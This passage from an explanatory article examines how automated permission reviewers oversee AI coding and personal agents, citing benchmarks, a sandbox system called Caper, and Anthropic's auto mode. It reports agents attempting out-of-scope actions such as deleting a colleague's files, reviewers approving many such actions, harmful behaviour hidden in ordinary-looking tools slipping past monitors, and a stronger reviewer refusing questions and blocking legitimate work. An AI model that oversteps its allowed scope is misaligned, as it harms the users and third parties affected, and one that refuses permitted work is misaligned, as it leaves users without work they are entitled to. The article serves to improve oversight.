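Miss rates were much higher in independent tests where the user's request was ambiguous. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AmPermBench, from 128 such requests, for example to clean up old files without saying which. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the benchmark allowed. More than a third of actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because they were edits inside the project. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so the 81% isn't a miss rate for ordinary use and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

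In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why reviewers fail on these tasks. They tested Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and found that the reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the reviewer approved the agent's attempt to delete a colleague's files.

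Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that were in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request to state the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and sent the same actions for review again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request → limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request → limits stated |
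|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the detailed review questions, and the product treats a refusal as a block. The stronger reviewer also blocked far more legitimate work.

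Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. By that standard, the reviewer should have stopped the deletion of a colleague's files and let the user clarify, even though nobody had stated a rule against it.

When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The clear request prevented the problem before the reviewer was needed. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so every statement was correct and complete. Real users will leave things out. The traveller might write "archive newsletters, but leave anything from a person" and forget about the airline's automatic notice of a changed flight.

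### Trying the action in a sandbox first

Stated limits don't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command such as `python tidy.py` will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that saves a copy of the sandbox, runs the command inside the sandbox and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

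In tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, 6.7% of 682 tasks with hidden or foreseeable dangers ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. When they hid harmful behaviour inside tools that looked ordinary, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers were testing their own design and ran each task once, but the gap on hidden behaviour is large. This is because five of the other systems had to decide without observing what the command did, while the sixth, YoloFS, summarised the changes after each command but left the agent to judge them.

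Caper can undo only what stays inside the sandbox, so it switches off outgoing internet access. It can't email a hotel to see what happens and then unsend the message. For a personal agent, the nearest equivalents to actions that can be undone are saving a draft and having an airline hold a fare for a day.

A sandbox can also replace many prompts. If an agent can change only a disposable copy of a project, the user doesn't need to approve each change and can review the finished work before using it. But useful work often requires access to things outside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation. Sandboxes are still useful with automated review. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, which reviews actions automatically, it recommended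 using it in isolated environments.

### What is left for the user to decide?

If a reviewer handles most individual actions, the user's main decisions are what the agent is for, what it may touch and what it must never do. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that these decisions matter a lot. Users can make them for each task instead of predicting them at setup.

In Claude Code, the command `claude auto-mode defaults` lists the reviewer's standard rules. Users can change which destinations the reviewer trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows, but not the fixed instructions for interpreting a user's consent, where Anthropic found most of the errors. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), settings inside a project can't switch on auto mode or bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't loosen the agent's restrictions in this way. Hedwig gives users more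 control over what it has learned by letting them see their stored preferences and revoke one without losing the rest.

Users will still find it hard to know which corrections to make, because they see the actions the reviewer blocks but not the dangerous ones it allows. In the earlier example, an agent attempts 25,000 actions a year, 12.5 of them dangerous. A reviewer that blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and 89% of dangerous ones would stop about 100 harmless actions and 11 dangerous ones. About nine in ten blocks would be mistakes, though this is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different tests. The user would see many reasons to add exceptions but few to add restrictions, since the one or two dangerous actions that got through might go unnoticed until they caused trouble.

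Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct.

Products could give users better feedback by showing them a few approved actions each week, chosen at random from those that can't be undone. The user would judge each one after the fact, when no task depends on the answer. Four a week would cover roughly the 200 irreversible actions a year in the earlier example. Nobody has tested this, and the review would come too late to stop the actions shown. But a traveller who found an unexpected letter to the landlord among them would have a specific reason to withdraw that permission before the agent wrote another.
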